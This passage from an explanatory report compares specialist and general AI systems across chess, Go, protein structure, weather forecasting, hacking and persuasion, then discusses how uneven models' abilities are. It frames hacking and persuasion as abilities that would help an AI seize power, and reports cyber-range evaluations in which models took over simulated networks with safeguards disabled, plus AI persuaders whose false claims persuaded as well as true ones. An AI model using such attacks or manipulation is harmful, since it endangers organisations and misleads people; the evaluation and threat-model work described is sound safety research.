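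In less than 24 hours, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go and beat a champion program at each, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that all earlier strong chess and shogi programs had relied on hand-made rules for judging positions. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine.

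### Language models at chess

Chess ratings use the Elo scale. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score, on average,

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points therefore means a score of about 91%. Ratings from different groups of players aren't directly comparable, because each scale depends on who plays in the group.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Stockfish had a rating of 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, had 3444 on a list that compares only chess engines. When Google launched Game Arena, a site where language models play each other, it conceded in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that engines like these "would beat every frontier model without a doubt".

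In 2025, language models were still far weaker at chess than specialist engines. OpenAI's o3 won that year's exhibition tournament for language models on Game Arena, but it was the only model in *LLM CHESS* (2025) to outperform the average chess.com user, whose rating is just 611.

Language models have since improved a great deal. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, had several models play 32 full games each against eight engines of different strengths. They converted the results to ratings on the scale of Lichess, another chess website, where human ratings come from fast games.

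| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| QUEEN, a language model joined to a chess network | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master (the next title down) | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

The best general models now play like strong amateurs. Estimates from 32 games are imprecise, but the gap between Gemini and the median grandmaster is too large to be due to luck.

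Chess is hard for these models partly because one bad move can lose a game. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 positions from human games and counted a move as a mistake if it cut the expected win rate by 10% or more. Gemini's first choice was a mistake in 11% of the positions, and QUEEN's in 2.9%. If mistakes were independent and equally likely on every turn, Gemini would have about a 1% chance (0.89⁴⁰) of playing a 40-move game without one, and QUEEN about a 31% chance.

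Newer general models are probably better at chess. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on Game Arena across ten games, including chess. Gemini 4 Carbon came first overall, 197 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ratings only compare language models with one another, but the same gain on the Lichess scale would bring Carbon to about 2400, still below the median FIDE master. Its actual gain at chess could be larger or smaller, because the overall ratings also depend on very different games, such as poker and bargaining.

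### Why the architecture is not the obstacle

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to play chess. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games, then trained the network to predict those estimates. The network plays the legal move it rates highest, without looking further ahead.

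The network has 270 million weights, far fewer than frontier models, and reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. But *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the same system rated only 2299 in a tournament against engines, so the label "grandmaster-level" needs some care. Engines exploit tactical errors that people miss in fast games.

Other researchers have trained transformers designed as language models to play about as well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, that learned chess and reached an estimated rating of 2630. QUEEN is closer to a general model with a new kind of input. It connects a small, ordinary language model to the inner layers of Leela's chess network, so that the language model can use the network's analysis of the position and explain its moves in English. When Bhaskar and colleagues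 replaced the chess network with a written description of the board, the rating of an early version of QUEEN fell from 1782 to 514.

So a transformer can play chess very well, but only if someone trains it for chess or gives it access to a network that already plays well. Improving a model's general ability doesn't reliably improve its chess. One estimate gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, a rating of about 1750, far above most of the models that *LLM CHESS* tested two years later. The two tests used different scales and methods, but the difference probably also depends on how much chess each model's training included.

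Given these results, specialist systems still deserve the credit for superhuman chess. The DeepMind network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and QUEEN uses Leela's. Neither plays nearly as well as the strongest engines, which still use search.

### Go, and general models that write game programs

The best Go programs are now so far ahead that top professionals play them with a handicap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the open-source program KataGo 2–1 after starting each game with two extra stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In the first game his estimated chance of winning passed 99%, but he then made one serious error and lost. He began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning. Before the match he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to IBTimes Australia's *World No.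 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

A program can be superhuman against opponents who play normally and still have blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into letting a large ring of its own stones be captured. People could learn to beat KataGo the same way.

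*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that general models were much worse at Go than at chess. The test had 1,000 positions, and an answer was correct if it was one of KataGo's candidate moves.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| A Go program trained to imitate beginners | 67.4% |
| LoGos, a language model with Go training | 88.1% |

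The three general models are old, and current ones may score much higher. LoGos is more informative. To build it, Ma and colleagues trained an open language model on ten million Go positions with KataGo's analysis, mixed with worked solutions in mathematics and programming, then used reinforcement learning to reward good moves. The larger version played at about the level of human professionals. The smaller one, whose score appears above, kept most of its other skills. It scored 93.2% on a mathematics test and 37.9% on difficult science questions, compared with 92.6% and 39.9% for the standard version of the same model.

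This is evidence against the strongest form of Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that unrelated tasks compete for space in a network. The competition seems to have been mild here, though the extra mathematics training may have hidden some of it. LoGos also depended on KataGo for training, so it shows that a general model can learn a specialist's skill, which is easier than surpassing it.

A general model could also write a specialist program instead of playing the game itself, but so far these programs are weak. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), programs that language models had helped to invent scored at most about 0.5% against Stockfish on its weakest setting. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave models one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. The top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only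 7% of games against the three best human-written ones. People have spent years on the human-written programs, so a longer trial might end differently.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence.

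The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, first searches databases for similar proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close in the folded protein, because a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The network combines these clues with what it learned from about 170,000 measured structures. It outputs three-dimensional coordinates for the atoms and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

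Researchers judge such systems at CASP, a contest that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score takes the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions, and averages the four percentages:

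GDT = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₄ + *p*₈)/4.

A prediction that places 70% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 90% within 2 and all of them within 4 scores 90. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in a 2020 protein structure prediction contest, and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper, Evans and colleagues report a median backbone error of about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. The contest mostly tested single, well-folded proteins, so its results are weaker evidence of accuracy on proteins that change shape or have no fixed shape.

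### Designing new proteins

Protein design is the reverse problem, in which the scientist knows what a protein should do and needs a sequence that will do it. A program called BindCraft runs AlphaFold backwards to find one. It starts with a random sequence, uses AlphaFold to predict whether the protein would attach to a target, and works out which changes to the sequence would improve the prediction. After many small changes, a second program adjusts the sequence to make the protein more stable. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues report in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) that 10% to 100% of designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target.

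Antibodies are harder to design than small binding proteins because they grip their targets with flexible loops, whose shapes are difficult to predict. Chai Discovery, a drug-design company, reported in 2025 that 16% of the antibodies from its Chai-2 model attached to their targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one that attached for half of the targets. Earlier computational methods had usually succeeded less than 0.1% of the time. The company reported a 68% success rate for small binding proteins. These are the company's own figures, and success rates from different sets of targets can't be compared directly.

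There is little evidence about how well general models do these tasks without specialist tools. Claude achieved its hit rate of up to 35% on small binding proteins by running specialist models. In *Generative artificial intelligence performs rudimentary structural biology modeling* (2024), Ille and colleagues had GPT-4 write out atomic coordinates directly. It produced plausible structures for single amino acids and, with help from a mathematics program, a simple spiral. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the task was also far easier than anything at CASP.

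GPT-Rosalind did well on RNA prediction but poorly against a simple DNA design program, which suggests that adapted general models can be competitive at some biological prediction even if they are not close to the best design tools. A fair test would be to enter a current general model in CASP without access to structure predictors.

### Weather forecasts

Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell. Google DeepMind's GraphCast instead learned to forecast from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier, then feeds each prediction back in until the forecast covers ten days. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared GraphCast with the leading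 physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It takes under a minute on one chip, while the physics-based forecast takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

The European centre put its own learned model into daily operation in February 2025 and found it up to 20% more accurate on some measures than its physics-based system, which it kept running. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with models built on GraphCast. These models predicted the paths of tropical storms more accurately than the service's physics-based model, but predicted the storms' strength less accurately.

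The learned weather models still depend on physics. GraphCast learned from past weather that a physics program reconstructed by filling the gaps between observations, and each forecast starts from a similar reconstruction.

A language model would have difficulty even writing out a forecast from GraphCast, which predicts 227 quantities at each of about a million points on the globe, or some 236 million numbers for every six-hour step.

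### When nobody does the task unaided

People play chess without help, so comparing them with AI is simple. But nobody can work out a protein's atomic coordinates or a ten-day global forecast in their head. Any working program beats unaided people at those tasks, so we learn almost nothing from comparing them.

It is more useful to compare a system with experts who have the best tools that existed before it. AlphaFold 2 passed this test in 2020, when it outperformed the other CASP teams, who were specialists using the best software they could build. Laboratory measurement remains the standard for judging its predictions. GraphCast beat the leading physics program in most of the 1,380 comparisons, but none of them included a local forecaster who combines that program with radar and long experience.

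The standard also rises once a specialist system is available. Biologists now use AlphaFold routinely, so a new system has to beat biologists who have it. This matters for safety too, because if an AI gains a skill by using a program that anyone can download, the people trying to stop it can use the same program.

### What these fields have in common

| Field | Training data | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
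| Chess and Go | Unlimited games under exact rules | Win, draw or loss | One move |
| Protein structure | About 170,000 measured structures | Distance from the measured structure | Coordinates for thousands of atoms |
| Weather | 39 years of reconstructed global weather | Error against what happened | Hundreds of millions of numbers |

In each field, developers had either a perfect simulator or a large body of measurements, and they could score results automatically. The protein and weather data were also numbers and coordinates, so a model trained on text had little initial advantage. The training used modest computing power by the standards of frontier models. GraphCast trained on 32 chips for about four weeks, which a small team could manage. AlphaZero needed thousands of chips, mostly to generate its practice games, but only for hours.

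Specialists may succeed first in other fields too, with general models following, but this pattern isn't much help in forecasting because the delay could be anywhere between one year and thirty. In mathematics, AlphaProof led in 2024 and general models caught up within a year. In chess, specialists passed the world champion in the 1990s, and in 2026 the general models in Bhaskar and colleagues' test were still well below the median grandmaster.

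The other reading is that the three fields are special because they meet the conditions above. This explains the record better, though not all the conditions matter equally. General models caught up in mathematics and programming even though both offer automatic scoring and almost unlimited practice, probably because people write proofs and programs as text, which general models already handle well. Chess complicates this explanation, because its moves are also easy to write as text and the web contains millions of games, but general models are still far behind.

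Lack of effort probably explains much of the remaining gap in chess. Stockfish is free, so a company gains little by making its general model match it, whereas customers will pay for better programming. QUEEN and LoGos show that researchers with small budgets can bring a language model to about the level of human professionals. Reaching engine level may be much harder, because an engine can check millions of positions in the time a large model takes to consider a few moves.

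The abilities that matter most in an AI takeover differ in how well they suit specialist systems. Some parts of weapons design resemble protein design in having physical measurements to learn from, so small specialist models could become superhuman at them first. Long-term strategy has no accurate simulator and no quick score, so successes in Go and weather forecasting are very weak evidence about which kind of system will master it first.

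A developer could test the second reading directly by adding AlphaFold's training data to a general model's training, with enough computing power to learn from it. If the model matched AlphaFold and kept its other skills, as LoGos largely did after learning Go, the specialists' lead in protein structure would be due more to a lack of competition than to the nature of the data.

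## Hacking and persuasion in general models

Hacking and persuasion would both help an AI system seize power. They have fewer exact rules and measurements to learn from than chess or weather, and the best published results in each come from general models.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours.

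Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to solve a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

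Ten attempts are too few to rank these models with confidence. The true success rate behind 3 wins in 10 could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A long attack also magnifies small differences in reliability. If each of the 32 steps had the same chance *p* of success and any failure ended the attempt, a model would finish with probability *p*³². It would need a *p* of about 96% to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish 60%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures only illustrate how a modest gain in general reliability, which would also help with programming or office work, can look like a sudden leap in hacking.

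### A harder network

The Last Ones had weak security and no one defending it. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

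On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times and GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes both successful models as general-purpose. They received a goal but no instructions for reaching it, then ran experiments and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

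The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. A set-up error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and AISI had to switch off some of Windows' defences. AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, which a bigger budget or better software around them might improve, but a less reasonable guide to their chances against a well-defended company. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security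 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges involving current software and hardware products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the hardest group. Astra's success rate at avoiding detection was 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. This weakness is especially important here because AISI's ranges had no defenders and so did not test it.

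### Expert or superhuman?

The evidence supports calling these models expert hackers, but it doesn't yet show that they are superhuman. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is an estimate, so nobody knows how quickly the best human team would finish. AISI has timed experts on more than a third of its shorter, self-contained hacking tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these, which take people eight hours or more, on every attempt, but AISI has few human times for them.

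Even "expert at greater speed" goes a little beyond the evidence. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took nearly two days, and a strong human team might have been faster. The clearer advantage is cost. Anyone with access to an unrestricted GPT-6.2 Astra and enough computing power could run a hundred such attacks at once for about $168 each.

Astra also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including a database system and a browser component. Finding them meets the standard of doing something no person has done. As with a modest new theorem, though, a good expert might have found them by looking in the same place.

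The direct hacking contests between AI and people predate the 2026 models. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran in 2025. In one, AI entries faced about 150 human teams over 48 hours. Four AI entries solved 19 of the 20 tasks, but the best human teams kept pace. In a harder competition with nearly 18,000 human players, the top AI entry solved 20 of 62 tasks and came 859th. A rematch with the 2026 models would be a much better test of whether they are superhuman than another simulated network.

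### Purpose-built security systems

That top entry, CAI, was a custom system that took its team about 500 hours to build. Another team spent 17 hours adjusting prompts for existing tools such as Claude Code. So many AI entries tied near the maximum score in the easier competition that its results can't be used to tell how much the extra engineering helped. CAI came first among the AI entries in the harder competition, which suggests that the engineering helped, though there were only four such entries.

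DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a larger test of purpose-built systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. It asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The finalists' systems combined commercial language models with older program-testing tools, so they are adapted specialists, like AlphaEvolve. Their scores are hard to compare with AISI's results because they competed against one another and worked on defence.

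AISI believes that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in programming and in working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This supports the view that superhuman abilities will appear first in general systems, but hacking is close to what those systems already learn, since it consists largely of reading and writing code, which developers train them on heavily. To find out what specialisation adds, testers could run a purpose-built security system on Zero Energy, then run its underlying general model alone with the same budget.

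### Persuading people in conversation

Unlike the hacking evidence, the persuasion evidence includes a comparison with human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

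The human persuaders had strong incentives, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in each expert group. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
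| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual debater, tournament winner or member of the public had an estimated effect above the AI average.

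The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants £1 and letting them donate any of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, but they may have been less suited to text than to their usual work.

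The AI persuaders were all general models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them to persuade by supplying information and gave them no special training. An earlier purpose-built system, IBM's Project Debater, had failed to match professional debaters' rhetoric.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants rarely noticed the difference.

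Calling the AI "superhuman" is fair under the conditions of the experiment, because an AI has no reason to type slowly in real life. But those conditions were narrow. The participants were paid to talk to strangers, only in text, and the researchers didn't test experienced politicians, salespeople or negotiators. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

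### Training a model to persuade

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a model trained for persuasion could beat a stronger general one. In the study, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train another model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the system sent the one predicted to persuade most.

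This method raised the effect of a small open model with 8 billion weights from about 6 points to 9. It then matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Focused training can therefore make up for a lot of general ability. However, a version of GPT-4o chose the replies, so the small specialist still depended on the kind of general model it had caught up with.

The selection method added only about 0.6 points on average to models that commercial developers had already trained extensively. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 added 3.5 points. Telling models to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic request to be persuasive, about as much as the selection method added to the open models. These results favour general models at the frontier, where persuasion training added the least.

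Larger models were also more persuasive, but by less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in the 2025 study that ten times as much training computation would add 1.6 points. How developers trained a model after its initial training on text often mattered more, so a well-designed specialist could still beat a larger general model that had not been trained to converse well.

### Why breadth helps, and where focus could win

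Hacking and persuasion both draw on language and broad knowledge. A hacker may have to read a manual, write a program, interpret an error message and change the plan, all within an hour. A persuader has to know about immigration in one conversation and hospital funding in the next, and answer whatever objection comes up. A specialist system trained from scratch would need to learn most of this, whereas a general model already has it.

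Practice is also harder to automate than in Go. A cyber range can check whether an attack succeeded, but AISI's ranges don't reproduce the employees and security staff of a real company. Practicing persuasion requires real listeners. The 2025 researchers collected tens of thousands of conversations for training, while AlphaGo Zero played millions of practice games. A developer could use language models as simulated listeners, but the system might then learn arguments that work only on language models.

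A specialist hacking system is still possible despite these obstacles. Parts of hacking have quick, automatic feedback, because a program either crashes or keeps running, so a company could train a system to find one type of flaw much better than any general model does. It could start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and retrain. In July 2026, AISI found that such models were only four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking.

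Developers lack the data on what changes people's minds that they would need to train a specialist in persuasion. A large advertising or campaigning business could collect far more of it than university researchers can. AISI has withheld most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models. A specialist trained on such data would probably still be an adapted general model.

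## How uneven the abilities of one general model are

General models have the best published results in hacking and persuasion, but the ones researchers tested at chess in 2026 still played like strong amateurs. Researchers call such an uneven profile "jagged". If one underlying ability drives everything a model does, a model that surpasses the best hackers should soon surpass the best strategists too, but if its abilities are largely separate, that could take years longer.

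### The consultants' experiment

The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff. Each consultant was randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

One assignment in the study had 18 parts and asked consultants to invent a product and plan its launch. *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier*, by study co-author Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, reports that consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. AI made consultants less accurate on the other assignment, a business case that required them to compare a spreadsheet with interviews. Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al.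 — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that 84.5% reached the right answer without AI, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had GPT-4.

The researchers pictured a jagged line between what AI can and can't do, with tasks that people find about equally hard on both sides. But they designed the business case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment shows that such gaps existed but not how common they were. It also measured people using the model, and some of the harm to the consultants' performance may have come from trusting a wrong answer from GPT-4 that they would have avoided on their own.

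### What two current models score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the company's September 2026 model with several others, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI gave no figures for Fable 5.1 on two of the tests below.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer difficult science questions | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Find the right item on a computer screen | 92.7% | – |
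| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a computer | 72.6% | – |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Do scientific analysis by typing commands | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Complete workflows in business software | 41.4% | 31.4% |

Leading models already beat PhD-level experts on GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing would earn 25%, but they are much less reliable at computer work. OSWorld tasks take Astra roughly 40 minutes each, and the OSWorld figure includes credit for unfinished tasks. If every step earned equal credit, a model that did eight of the ten steps in each task would score 80% without finishing any. On AutomationBench, the best model in OpenAI's comparison scores well under half, which is too low for a company that needs its invoices right every time.

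Comparing the two models with each other tells us more about unevenness than comparing one model's percentages across tests, because the tests differ in difficulty. A model with perfectly even abilities would still do well on an easy test and badly on a hard one. Astra leads by ten points on AutomationBench and trails by almost eight on Humanity's Last Exam. If a single ability determined every score, the same model should lead on both, though differences in the test settings could also explain the reversal.

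### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. A model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

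ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's model the same way. Between requests, it keeps only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and it condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this lowest result is 34 points above Astra's best with the Standard harness. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, but with the Standard harness it struggled mainly to carry forward what it had learned. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

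ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models, and believes a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. Astra's higher score, 99.9%, is more relevant to what an AI system could do in practice, since whoever runs Astra can preserve its reasoning. But the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because both came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much Sol gained from the same two kinds of memory.

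ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and people needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to take longer to overtake people on this measure. The result does not show superhuman ability, because the players were not chosen for their skill and the best puzzle-solvers might have beaten Astra easily. ARC Prize is also "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike the real world.

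### The common factor in test scores

Other researchers have found evidence that a model's abilities rise and fall together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain it. The same methods work on AI models. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescale every column to have an average of zero and the same spread. They look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*, and *v*ⱼ is the weight on that test, the model's general score is

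*G*ᵢ = Σⱼ *v*ⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ.

This sum is called the first principal component. Factor analysis, a closely related method, looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why the test scores are correlated. Both methods report how much of the variation in the table they can account for. In the simplest case, with *K* tests and the same positive correlation *r* between every pair, the first component accounts for a share of

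(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*.

If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first principal component explains about 92% of the variance in standardized scores. It would explain 25% even if the tests were unrelated, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 language models on eight tests of abilities including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. A formula fitted to weaker models also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. This is stronger evidence of shared ability than the 80% figure, because the prediction could easily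 have failed.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found less unified abilities in 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 era, tested on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors fitted the scores best, with comprehension accounting for 33% of the variation, predicting text for 31% and reasoning for 17%. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so training that improves one ability may damage another.

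Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a later analysis of harder and more varied tests, found that the first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The second component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at working as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude.

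These figures probably overstate how closely abilities are linked. Newer language models tend to be better than older ones at most things, which produces correlations even between unrelated skills. Shoe size and reading skill are strongly correlated among schoolchildren for a similar reason, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own finding of a median correlation of 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

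One remedy is to compare only models of about the same age, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did with four tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This could mean that models have become more specialised, but with so few models, one unusual model could have produced the whole change.

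### How one factor fits an uneven profile

A single model's abilities could still be uneven even if one common factor fully explained the differences between models' scores. Suppose three models take tests in three fields, each scaled so that the best human scores 100.

| Model | Science questions | Programming | Running an office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Middle | 90 | 70 | 30 |
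| Newest | 110 | 90 | 50 |

Each new model gains 20 points in every field, so the correlations are perfect and the first component accounts for all the variation. But the newest model beats the best human only at science questions. If progress continues at the same rate, the next model will also win at programming, and it will take three more models to win at running an office.

The statistics don't capture this unevenness because rescaling subtracts each column's average, and the profile is uneven because those averages differ. The analyses also compare models only with one another, not with people. For many abilities to become superhuman together, as Shah suggested, AI must also need about the same level of shared ability to beat people in each field. The correlations don't show whether it does.

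### Where the gaps come from

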